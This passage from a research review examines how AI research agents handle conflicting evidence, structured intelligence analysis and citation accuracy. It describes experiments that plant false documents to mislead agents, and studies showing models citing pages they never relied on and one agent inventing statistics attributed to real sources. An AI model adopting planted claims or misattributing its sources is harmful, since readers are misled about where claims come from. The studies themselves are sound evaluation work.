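3. Each agent reads this summary, looks at its own document again, and either keeps its answer or changes it.
4. The process repeats for up to three rounds, or until no agent changes its answer. The aggregator's last answer is the final one.

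Wang and colleagues compared this with using no documents, with putting all the documents in one prompt, and with Astute RAG, which groups the documents and the model's own knowledge into consistent clusters and answers from the most reliable one. These are the percentages of correct responses on RAMDocs:

| Method | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 5.8 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
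| All documents in one prompt | 32.6 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Astute RAG | 31.8 | 20.8 | 13.0 |
| MADAM-RAG | 34.4 | 26.4 | 28.0 |

The gain over a single prompt is small. For Llama it is nine questions out of 500, which could easily be chance. The method can also need about 20 model calls for a typical question instead of one. The gain was much larger on FaithEval, an existing test with altered documents and one right answer per question, where Llama's score rose from 27.3% to 43.1%. The debate seems to help more when the model only has to reject a false answer than when it must also keep several true ones.

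Unbalanced evidence made the simpler methods less accurate. In a subset of 200 questions with two valid answers, the researchers kept one document supporting one answer and increased the number supporting the other from one to three. Accuracy with a single prompt fell by up to 8 points because the model tended to leave out the answer with less support, while MADAM-RAG's accuracy varied less. When the researchers instead added one to three false documents, accuracy fell by 46 points for both the single prompt and Astute RAG. MADAM-RAG also became less accurate but still outperformed both.

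MADAM-RAG has no step for grading sources. The aggregator can reject 1998 only because it fits badly with the other documents, the rest of its own passage, or what the model learned in training. The false documents in RAMDocs may make this too easy. Swapping one name leaves the kind of mismatch that Jeripity Venkata thinks helped the models in the 2021 study, whereas someone who plants a false story will usually write the whole page to fit it.

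### Training a model to reason about each document

In work first posted in December 2025, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, trained a single model to write out its reasoning in a fixed format, which they call a trace. It has three stages:

1. The model labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one, or irrelevant. It notes the key fact from each useful document and gives every document a rough rating for source quality.
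2. It names the kind of conflict, using Cattan and colleagues' categories.
3. It writes an answer with citations, or a fixed sentence saying that the evidence is insufficient.

For the same-sex marriage question, the model would record the three figures in its trace, classify the conflict as outdated information, and answer with the latest figure. A developer who sees a wrong answer can check the trace to find out whether the model misread a page or chose the wrong category.

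The researchers trained four small open models on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others, of which 128 had too little evidence for an answer. The results for Qwen2.5-7B show the general pattern. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Long prompt, before → after training | 40-word prompt, before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing when it should | 0.43 → 0.91 | 0.03 → 0.88 |
| Handling the conflict as its type requires | 0.81 → 0.78 | 0.74 → 0.77 |
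| Claims both supported and cited | 0.62 → 0.84 | 0.03 → 0.84 |
| Giving the correct answer, where there is one | 0.56 → 0.69 | 0.76 → 0.69 |

The refusal score combines the share of needed refusals that the model made with the share of its refusals that were justified. After training, it rose sharply for all four models. The score for giving the correct answer rose in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, so training mainly taught the models when to decline and did not reliably help them pick the right side. The score of 0.03 for supported claims is misleadingly low, because the 40-word prompt doesn't specify a citation format and the measure doesn't count any claim without a citation.

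Models trained on the answers alone, without the traces, did worse on every measure under the short prompt, which suggests that the traces helped. But the refusal examples in the training and test sets drew on the same earlier dataset, so the models may partly have learned what that dataset's unanswerable questions look like. The gain could be smaller on questions from elsewhere.

### What changes when the model does its own searching

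CONFLICTS and RAMDocs give the model all the documents at once, but a research agent has to find documents and decide when it has read enough. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests how much this matters. One of its 100 tasks asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document names the supplier, so the agent has to combine certificate records with delivery records. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer, Brindle Components. The researchers then add one short trade review that names a different company, Orison Fabrication.

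| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89% | 1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% | 16% |

In one set of GPT-5.4 runs, the agent found at least one of the true records in every task, but it searched an average of 4.5 times when the false document was available, down from 7.1 without it. When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-5.4 all the records together with the false document, it got 91 of 100 tasks right, compared with 12 in the matching search test. A model can therefore score well on a test that supplies all the documents and still do poorly as an agent that has to search for them.

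The task is harder than most real research because only the false document states an answer outright, whereas on the web someone has usually stated the true answer too. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, GPT-5.4's score rose from 12 to 63. The agent was less likely to adopt the false claim when it appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post, but about as likely to adopt it from an official audit as from the trade review.

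A general instruction to verify the evidence raised the score from 12 to 28. More specific instructions to treat summaries differently from underlying records raised it to 64 or 67. However, the researchers wrote the specific instructions knowing what the false document would look like, which a developer usually won't know.

Zhu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that better models will solve this, though the study compared only three models on the open-source agents. The highest-rated of the three, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, adopted the false conclusion in 60% of reports with one agent and 65% with the other. Yet it had identified every planted document as false when asked to check each one separately with a search tool. A model can therefore catch a false document when asked to check it and still fail to do so in the middle of a long project. DeepSeek's perfect score on the separate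 check doesn't measure how good it is at spotting falsehoods in general, because the researchers kept only documents that all their checking models caught.

Newer models have replaced most of those in these experiments, so the exact rates will have changed. The models' preference for pages that seem to answer the question directly is the finding most likely to last, since it appeared with Llama 2 in 2024 and again with GPT-5.4 in 2026. The finding that models favor papers over blogs and news articles comes from a single study, and developers should retest it before relying on it.

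## Testing rival explanations against the evidence

A research agent that stops searching once one page offers an answer is much like an analyst who settles on the first explanation that fits. Intelligence agencies try to train analysts out of this habit with *structured analytic techniques*, which are set procedures for writing down hypotheses, evidence and assumptions so others can check them. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) says that the US reform act of 2004 made such techniques mandatory and that they became a standard part of analysts' training. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA.

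In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (ACH), Heuer explains that analysts usually pick the answer that seems most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. It often does, because most evidence fits several explanations. A fever, for example, shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. In ACH, the analyst therefore compares all the explanations at once and looks mainly for evidence against them.

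### The eight steps

1. List the possible hypotheses, preferably with colleagues who have different backgrounds. Reject a hypothesis only if there is evidence against it, since a well-planned deception may leave no evidence in its favour.
2. List the evidence, including your own assumptions and anything you would expect to see but don't.
3. Draw a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item of evidence. Work along each row, marking the item as consistent with each hypothesis, inconsistent with it, or irrelevant.
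4. Reword or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to distinguish between them.
5. Work down the columns and rank the hypotheses. The one with the least evidence against it is probably the likeliest.
6. Find the few items that decide the ranking, and ask what would change if they were wrong.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the losers.
8. Name future events that would change the judgment.

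Heuer's example is India's nuclear tests of 1998. US agencies had reported no indication that India would test soon. Heuer argues that ACH would have led analysts to also consider the hypothesis that India was preparing a test and hiding the preparations, and then to ask whether they could expect to see any sign of it. This is plausible, but he chose the example knowing that India had tested.

### Three explanations for a cargo

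Suppose an analyst wants to know whether the heavy crates a freighter delivered held centrifuge parts, ordinary machine tools or artillery rockets. The analyst has five reports and scores each one against each hypothesis, giving 0 if the report fits the hypothesis or is irrelevant to it, 1 if it is inconsistent, and 2 if it is strongly inconsistent.

| Report | Centrifuge parts | Machine tools | Rockets |
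|---|---|---|---|
| The shipping papers list machine tools | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The crates went to a tractor factory that buys machine tools every year | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The ship kept its tracking signal on throughout the voyage | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Armed guards kept dockers away from the crates | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| An exile group passes on a man's story that he packed the crates with centrifuge parts | 0 | 2 | 2 |
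| **Total against** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

The shipping papers seem to support the machine tools explanation, but a smuggler would have written the same thing, so step 4 is to remove their row. Removing it leaves the totals the same and keeps anyone from mistaking the papers for support.

Centrifuge parts have the lowest total, so they rank first. But the analyst knows nothing about the man in the last row, and the exile group may have its own reasons for passing on his story. Without his report, the totals are 2, 1 and 2, and machine tools rank first. Because his report changes the ranking, the analyst should check him before doing anything else.

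This check fails if the table contains copies. If three websites repeat the man's story and the analyst enters each as a separate report, the totals become 2, 7 and 8, and removing any one row still leaves centrifuge parts well ahead. The analyst has to merge the copies into one row first, and ACH includes no step for this. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, describe an earlier experiment in which people using ACH tended to score two perfectly correlated clues as if they were independent. Making the overlap more obvious strengthened the tendency.

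### Experiments with analysts and students

*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) and a 2018 paper by Mandel and colleagues report on the same experiment, so it should count only once. The experiment involved 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. Half, chosen at random, had half a day of ACH training and then used the method, while the other half worked however they liked.

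The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language or being under 40, were in each tribe. The man had taken a truth serum, so his answers were reliable. Bayesian updating, treating the traits as independent, makes him most likely a Conda (46%), followed by a Dengo (31%), a Bango (15%) and an Acanda (8%).

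| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the population figures | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Ranked some tribes equal | 20 of 25 | 3 of 16 |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities, which should be 100% | 177% | 154% |
| Correlation between ratings of each trait's usefulness and its real usefulness | 0.68 | 0.17 |

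The differences in average error and in the totals may be due to chance. The last row is the clearest result in ACH's favour. Analysts who used the method were much better at recognising which evidence was informative, but this did not improve their answers.

The population figures help to explain why. On the traits alone, the man is slightly more likely to be an Acanda (36%) than a Conda (33%). Conda is more likely overall only because the tribe is six times as large, and ACH gives no guidance on base rates. Following the method exactly might not have helped either. If an analyst marks a trait as inconsistent whenever fewer than half of a tribe would match the man, three tribes tie on five inconsistencies each and Dengo has seven. The tie breaks in favour of Conda if the analyst counts the worst mismatches double and deletes the two traits that fit no tribe. The answer therefore depends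 on scoring choices that ACH leaves to the analyst.

Karvetski and Mandel used evidence closer to real intelligence. They gave 227 Canadian graduates six cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and claims from two informants with Admiralty grades. The participants had already estimated how likely a claim with each grade was to be true, so the researchers could work out what those estimates implied.

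People who used ACH came no closer to those implied answers than people who didn't, and they were slightly less consistent. When the researchers repeated a case with the two possibilities swapped, the ACH group's probabilities shifted by 22 points on average and the other group's by 18. With ACH, a report that a participant considered no better than a coin toss still had about 30% of the effect of a perfectly reliable one, so several worthless reports could outweigh a good one. Like Samet's captains, the participants also seem to have treated an unknown source as a bad one, since on average they gave a claim graded F3 only a 44% chance of being true.

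Other experiments looked at confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Martha Whitesmith tested the version of ACH that the UK government teaches its analysts, using a scenario adapted from the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. But she had only 46 participants, so she would have missed a medium-sized effect about half the time.

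Cheikes, Brown and colleagues found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004) that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among people with no professional experience of analysis. The professionals had shown less bias to begin with, and the study had only 24 participants. In *Test of the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses in Legal Decision-Making* (2021), participants did not show the expected bias, with or without ACH. Both groups favoured evidence that the suspect was innocent, and those with ACH seem not to have applied it properly.

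The Federation of American Scientists (2006) drew attention to a 2000 paper in which Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, found that ACH had significant advantages over less formal approaches. But the later experiments make it hard to argue that ACH reliably improves accuracy.

### What the experiments could and could not test

Critics object that ACH's scoring rule ignores supporting evidence. Mandel and colleagues imagine one hypothesis with four strongly supporting reports and one strongly contrary one, and another with one weakly supporting report and one weakly contrary one. ACH ranks the second hypothesis higher because its contrary report is weaker. They suspect that the rule comes from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but intelligence questions are usually about particular events, and a single contrary report rarely settles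 them.

Small differences in scoring can also reverse a ranking. Suppose five reports count weakly against hypothesis A and three count somewhat more strongly against B. An analyst who scores each of the five as 1 and each of the three as 2 gets totals of 5 against A and 6 against B, and prefers A because its total is lower. A colleague who reserves 2 for overwhelming evidence scores all eight as 1, gets 5 and 3, and prefers B, even though the two agree about every report.

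Defenders can answer that the totals were never meant to decide the answer. "You, not the matrix, must make the decision," Heuer wrote, and an analyst who disagrees with the matrix should look for what it leaves out. On this view, ACH mainly helps colleagues see where they disagree and leaves a record of the reasoning. Those benefits are real, but a test of the final answer's accuracy would not measure them.

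Another defence is that the experimental problems were too tidy. The tribes task supplied every hypothesis, gave exact percentages and ruled out lying, so ACH could not help analysts think of a missing explanation or suspect deception. Dhami and colleagues reply that they see no reason why a method that fails on an easy problem should work on a harder one. This is only partly convincing, because people who already have the full list of hypotheses cannot benefit from being told to make one. Karvetski and Mandel used graded informants, which dealt with the complaint that the evidence was too certain, but they also supplied both hypotheses.

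The analysts also departed from the method. Only 5 of the 25 ranked the tribes by contrary evidence alone, as they had been taught, and 9 reached a final conclusion that didn't match their own table. The experiment therefore measured ACH as analysts use it after a short course. An agency deciding whether to pay for the course needs that result, but it doesn't show what would happen if software followed every step.

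Other structured techniques have even less direct evidence. In a key assumptions check, analysts list what their judgment takes for granted and question each item. In devil's advocacy, someone argues against the prevailing view. Mandel and colleagues say that agencies adopted most such techniques because they looked sensible, with little testing. The nearest support for devil's advocacy in Dhami and colleagues' review is a 1984 experiment in which people imagined how they would respond if the same evidence pointed the other way. This made them less inclined to dismiss conflicting evidence, but no one was appointed to argue against them.

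Averaging did better in the tribes experiment. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, and then averaging them across all 50 analysts, cut the error from 23 points to 9. Groups of three gave most of the benefit of averaging. Some of the improvement was mechanical, since averaging random answers reduced their error by a similar amount. But averaging the analysts' answers also ranked the tribes more accurately, which averaging random answers did not do.

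### When a language model fills in the table

Large tables are tedious for people to fill in. Seven hypotheses and 200 reports make 1,400 cells, and an analyst who spent a minute on each would need more than 23 hours. A language model could fill them in far faster, and ordinary software could then recalculate the ranking with each report removed in turn. A program can also apply one scoring rule throughout. In the tribes experiment, four of the five people who were consistent in scoring the evidence chose the right tribe, compared with 9 of the 29 who weren't. This result favours automation, but five people are too few to prove much.

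The quality of the scores is less certain. *Benchmarking graph construction by large language models for coherence-driven inference* (2025) describes a case study based on a 1988 incident in which the crew of a US Navy warship shot down an Iranian airliner they had mistaken for an attacking aircraft. The philosopher Paul Thagard had rated by hand how well statements from the investigation fitted each explanation. In 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT 4 rate each of the same pairs ten times, and judged its ratings "superhuman".

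The comparison covers one expert and one famous case. The model had probably learned in training that the aircraft was an airliner, which could have influenced its ratings. An analyst working on a live case doesn't know the answer beforehand. *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025) describes the same test, so it isn't a second confirmation.

Research on generating hypotheses is also at an early stage. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) found that the models of the time, which were much less capable than current ones, summarised documents well but struggled to speculate usefully or organise the evidence. *Before the Action* (2026) gives models instructions based on ACH and other techniques, including a premortem, in which the model assumes that its leading hypothesis is wrong and works out why. The evaluator then compares two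 complete sets of hypotheses. This is useful for judging the first step of ACH, generating hypotheses, but a model that lists good hypotheses may still rank them badly.

*What to Make Sense of in the Era of LLM?* (2026), a preliminary study, tests models on a task closer to an analyst's job. The models read ten documents and propose hypotheses about possible terrorist activity, either freely or through a fixed series of steps. The researchers check whether the models extract the relevant facts and whether their hypotheses match an answer key. They compare the models with crowd workers from an earlier study, so even if the models did clearly better, that would be little evidence of how they compare with trained analysts.

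There is therefore a strong argument for using AI to save labour, but little evidence that it makes the conclusions more accurate. There is also a danger that when one model lists the explanations, searches for evidence and scores it, the same assumption will shape all three steps, even though the finished table looks like the result of three separate checks. Suppose a model starts with the assumption that the freighter carried something illegal. It lists centrifuge parts and rockets as possible cargoes but leaves out machine tools. It then searches for evidence of those two cargoes, and may never find the report about the tractor factory. Finally, it scores an ambiguous report, such as the one about the guards, to fit its initial assumption.

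Step 6 may not expose a missing explanation. If the table above had no column for machine tools, removing the doubtful story would leave centrifuge parts and rockets tied at 2, with no sign that machine tools should be ahead of both. Filling in the table ten times and averaging the scores would reduce random variation, but it wouldn't add the missing column.

*Analytica* (2026), which compares several AI analysis methods, gives some indirect evidence for this worry. Methods that differed only in how they drew conclusions from the same evidence tended to agree. The two best methods also agreed fairly closely, although they gathered evidence differently. The researchers suggest that better methods converge on the correct analysis. Shared errors could also explain the agreement, because both methods used the same component to reach their conclusions.

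People show a similar pattern. In *The CACHE study* (2008), Convertino, Billman and colleagues had students analyse a case with a shared version of ACH. Like-minded groups showed more bias than people who worked alone or in groups with differing initial views. Using ACH does not seem to make up for a lack of disagreement within a group.

A developer can reduce the danger by giving the steps to different models. One would write the hypotheses from the question alone, before anyone has collected documents. Another would search for evidence for and against each hypothesis, and a third would score each cell without seeing the totals. But models from different companies can share biases too, as their ratings of news outlets showed, so a person should also read the list of hypotheses and ask what is missing. This takes a few minutes for seven hypotheses, while checking all 1,400 scores by hand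 would be impractical.

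## Tracing each statement to its source

Readers can check the few scores that decide an answer, or the sentences of a synthesis, only if they can trace each one to its evidence. Most AI systems offer a link at the end of the sentence, which is often not enough.

### What a reader needs to recover

Suppose a synthesis of the ship story contains the sentence "Aircraft were already in the air when officials stopped the operation", with a link to a website that retold CNN's article. To judge the sentence, a reader needs five things:

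| What the reader needs | In this case |
|---|---|
| Original source | Two unnamed people who spoke to CNN |
| Passage | The lines in CNN's article that attribute the detail to them |
| Date | An article of 18 September 2026 about events that spring |
| Intermediaries | CNN, then the website |
| The model's own contribution | It joined two facts into one sentence and dropped the attribution |

The link leads only to the last intermediary. A patient reader could work back from there to CNN, but neither page would show what the model did. The model contributed little here, but in other cases it might translate, calculate, or infer something, such as "drove evasively" in McMahon's example. The system has to record these steps as it works because nobody can reliably reconstruct them later.

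Many research agents keep a log of their searches and the pages they opened. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues that this log, which records what the agent did, is a poor substitute for a record of which source supports each claim. A developer can use the log to find a fault, but a reader checking the sentence about the aircraft would still have to look through every page listed.

### The sourcing rules for US intelligence

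ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, usually called ICD 206, sets the general rules. The current version dates from 2015 and has three main parts:

- **Citations.** Analysts add a numbered endnote whenever the text names a source or a judgment depends on one. The note gives the originator, an identifier that lets the reader find the document, its title, date and secrecy level, and the page number if there is one. It should point to the most original source that is fit to use, so an analyst would cite CNN and not the retelling.
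- **Source descriptors.** These briefly describe a source's quality in words, including its access to the information, possible bias, possible deception and age. For intelligence sources, the description has to come from the source document. An analyst who changes it substantially must say so and give a reason.
- **Source summary statements.** These assess all the sources together. They cover the strengths and weaknesses, the sources that matter most, and where sources corroborate or conflict with one another.

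The last two would have helped with Curveball, by preserving the warning that the agencies could not confirm his story and by showing how much of the reporting came from him. But the directive only "strongly encourages" summary statements. It says they matter more as the number of sources grows, which makes them especially useful for an AI synthesis of hundreds of pages.

ICD 206 also lets analysts list further reading, but not merely to show how much research they did. If a source might change or disappear, as a web page can, the agency must normally keep a record of it for at least a year.

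The directive covers only the types of product that agencies have put on a central list, and an agency can ask to exempt one of those. Agencies remove the sourcing from anything they publish. In a crisis or a time-sensitive military operation, they can send out a product without full sourcing if they reissue it with the sources within 30 days. This is understandable, because a late warning may be useless. But the plan to board the Chinese ship was such an operation, and a sourced copy a month later would not have helped the commanders.

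ICD 206 gives little guidance on web pages and none on AI. ICS 206-01, a more detailed standard for open sources, covers both. FAS lists it as *Citation and Reference for Publicly Available Information, Commercially Available Information, and Open Source Intelligence*, dated 2 December 2024. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a 2017 standard that was not public.

One part of the standard covers companies that resell other people's data. According to Pangea Research's guide to the standard, the citation should name who created or owns the original data, where it is hosted, and any changes made along the way. For example, a company that sells ship positions may buy them from someone else's network of receivers and fill the gaps with estimates. Without these details in the citation, a reader could mistake an estimated position for an observed one.

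The standard also treats AI tools as sources. According to Pangea Research's guide, analysts should record enough detail for readers to judge the output, such as the model's version, settings, accuracy and training data. In *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT*, Mason reproduces the standard's sample descriptor for a generative AI tool. It names an invented platform and quotes the prompt, which asks for a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*.

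This is a useful start, but analysts will often be unable to describe a commercial model's training data because the company hasn't published it. Readers also can't use the prompt to repeat the result, since the same prompt can produce different text the next day and companies withdraw old models. A saved copy of the output is more useful than the prompt. If the Beijing report takes a fact from *National Geographic*, ICD 206's preference for the most original source means the analyst should open the magazine and cite it for that fact, and cite the model for what it added.

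**ICD 505.** ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) covers the agencies' use of AI in general. Agencies must tell people who receive intelligence data, for example through a watermark, if AI produced or "substantially influenced" it. They must keep data traceable between an AI system's inputs and outputs. Where relevant, they must also design their systems so that analysts can meet ICD 203 and ICD 206, which partly fills the gap McMahon pointed out a year earlier. Staff remain accountable for any analysis they base on AI.

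Each of these duties has limits:

- Agencies can leave out the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect sources and methods.
- They have to maintain traceability only "to the maximum extent practicable".
- Apart from a section on risk management, the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency hasn't modified and that its staff use lawfully and on the same terms as everyone else.
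- It also exempts products under test before a purchase, and some tools that a parent department supplies for non-intelligence work.

The exemption for free tools may matter most in open-source work. Under ICD 505, an analyst who pastes news articles into a free chatbot and uses the summary does not have to tell anyone, although ICS 206-01 would still call for a citation in a product it covers.

The chatbot in the ship case drew on classified databases, so it was presumably not an unmodified public tool. It is less clear whether ICD 505 applied to the analyst, because Special Operations Command is a military command and not one of the 18 intelligence agencies. With a notice, the commanders would have known that AI was involved, which might have prompted an earlier check, but they would not have known which statement to check.

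### Citation precision and recall

Researchers usually score citations with two measures. *Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a citation that have at least one supporting citation. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

Suppose a synthesis about a freighter makes ten claims that need a citation:

| Claims | Number of claims | Citations attached | Citations that support the claim |
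|---|---|---|---|
| Cited sources support the claim | 6 | 10 | 9 |
| Cited sources do not support it | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| No citation | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **12** | **9** |

Recall is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and precision is 9 out of 12, or 75%. If the system removed the two citations in the second row, precision would rise to 90%, but the reader would be no better off, and recall would still be 60%.

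The scores also depend on what counts as support. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a language model grade citations, and its instructions for precision accept a passage that supports only some key points of a sentence. Suppose one of the two claims in the second row is that the freighter left on Tuesday carrying machine tools, and the cited page confirms only the departure. The citation would pass this looser test. If the other claim's citation passed in the same way, precision would be 92% and recall would still be 60%.

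Neither measure penalises omissions. A system that deleted the four bad claims would score 100% on recall, even if one of them addressed the reader's question. The measures also don't test whether a claim is true, since a cited page can be wrong.

### Whether the model used the source it cites

A citation can also support a sentence that the model did not base on it. A chatbot asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from its training, then look through the retrieved pages for one that mentions Berlin and cite it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this *post-rationalization*. It defines a citation as *faithful* only if the page was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and influenced it. Some systems write the whole answer first and search for citations afterwards, so their citations can't be faithful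 in this sense.

An answer looks the same whether or not the model relied on the passages it cites, so Wallat and colleagues tested for reliance by changing the passages. They gave Command R+, a model designed for RAG, real search questions with five Wikipedia passages each. After it answered, they copied a short phrase from the answer into a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, then ran the question again. If the model had relied on the original passage, there would be no reason for it to cite the altered one.

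When new answers repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time if it was a random passage, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. The researchers then added four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the Ledger article was still there.

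They also asked how often the model would have cited each altered passage without the planted words. For passages cited elsewhere in the answer, the rate was 100%, because the researchers had chosen them for having already been cited. Planting the words lowered it to between 79% and 90%. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55% is therefore hard to interpret, because the model might have cited many of their passages anyway.

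The test on relevant but uncited passages doesn't have this problem. In that test, the model switched to the altered passage for 14%, 9% and 15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set that used other web pages. These rates are well below 57%, but the studies used different models, prompts and scoring rules, so the gap doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

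Khan and Bhuyan also tested three research agents that other teams had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one was slightly worse on one set of questions. The test would probably have detected an improvement of seven points or more. But the agents had learned to search, and the test gave them five fixed passages and did not let them search.

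A more charitable reading of all these results is that the model may just be following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered passage does contain the words the researchers planted. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied.

Someone who only wants to confirm that Berlin is the capital of Germany needs a page that supports the claim, and can ignore how the model arrived at it. Faithfulness, meaning whether the model actually relied on the page it cites, matters more when an agency withdraws a report, because a reader who trusts unfaithful citations will misidentify which conclusions relied on that report. A developer can test for faithfulness by removing the cited page and running the question again. If the model still makes the claim with no other page to support it, the claim probably came from the model's training.

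### Audits up to 2025

In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations in answers from four early AI search engines. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those products have changed or closed, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

Larger audits followed in 2025. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup to test answers to medical questions. Pranav Narayanan Venkit and colleagues built DeepTRACE, which tested AI search engines and research agents on contested topics and on questions that require expertise. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC published a study that October testing answers to questions about the news.

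| Audit | Sample | Who judged | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SourceCheckup | 7 models, 800 questions, about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources | A language model, with checks by doctors | Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers lacked full support from their sources |
| DeepTRACE | Several commercial products, about 300 questions | A language model, with checks by people | Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% |
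| EBU and BBC | ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, about 3,000 answers in 14 languages | Journalists from 22 broadcasters | 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems |

SourceCheckup's headline figure looks worse than DeepTRACE's partly because SourceCheckup fails a whole answer for one unsupported statement. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the answers had at least one such statement. If the errors fell at random, an answer with five statements would be fully supported only 17% of the time. Just over half of the answers were fully supported, so the errors must have been concentrated in some answers. A reader who finds one bad citation therefore has good reason to check the others in the same answer.

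The EBU and BBC's 31% figure for answers with serious sourcing problems averages the results of four products that performed very differently. Gemini had serious sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, and each of the other three had them in fewer than 25%. The journalists collected the answers in May and June 2025, and all four products have changed since.

### Audits of research agents in 2026

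In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with citations. Software opened each link, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant. But the rate at which pages supported the facts ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, and it was 54% for the newer Claude Opus 4.6. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence that the sentence is correct.

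There is reason to be cautious about the exact percentages. The researchers describe a set of 130 questions, but every model's success rate is a multiple of one in thirty, which suggests that each model may have answered only 30. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a cited page could be marked as failing to support a sentence that the model never meant it to support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that another test, *DeepResearch Bench*, found citation accuracy of 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. These results don't refute the lower ones, because the models and the scoring both differed, but they show that no single figure describes how well AI systems cite.

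Onweller and colleagues then varied how many times two of the models could use a tool, for example to run a search. The table shows how often the cited pages supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The researchers think that the models lose track of which fact came from which page as the pages pile up. This is plausible, but a longer search may also lead a model to make more claims, and more specific ones, which are harder to support. This doesn't mean agents should search less, because in the DRNOISE experiments they went wrong by stopping as soon as a false page gave them an answer.

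In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) investigated where citations go wrong in AI research agents. They used 20 research tasks to audit the three open-source systems that ranked highest on a public leaderboard in May 2026. In these systems, searcher programs extract text from web pages, researcher programs turn it into notes, and an orchestrator program writes the final report. When a sentence in a report lacked support, they traced it back through the programs, comparing each one's output with its input.

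| System | Citation recall | Errors that began with the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

Here, a hallucination is a statement that the program's input did not fully support. The other errors were missing or incomplete citations, or reliance on material that itself lacked a citation.

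MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit scored low for quite different reasons. MS-Agent sometimes cited the internal number of a note instead of the web page it came from, so readers couldn't follow the citation even if the sentence was right. Better record-keeping could fix this. TrajectoryKit repeatedly invented precise statistics and attributed them to real sources. Its reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of overall quality, which suggests that such measures can fail to detect fabricated figures.

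A language model made these judgments too. It chose the same label as people did for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences from AI-Q, so the breakdown by type of error is approximate.

Programs that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in between 1% and 15% of the sampled output. AI-Q's searcher, which summarised several documents together, made mistakes in 62% of sentences, and the researcher that turned its output into notes made mistakes in 71%. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate trial, they told the orchestrator not to use uncited information.

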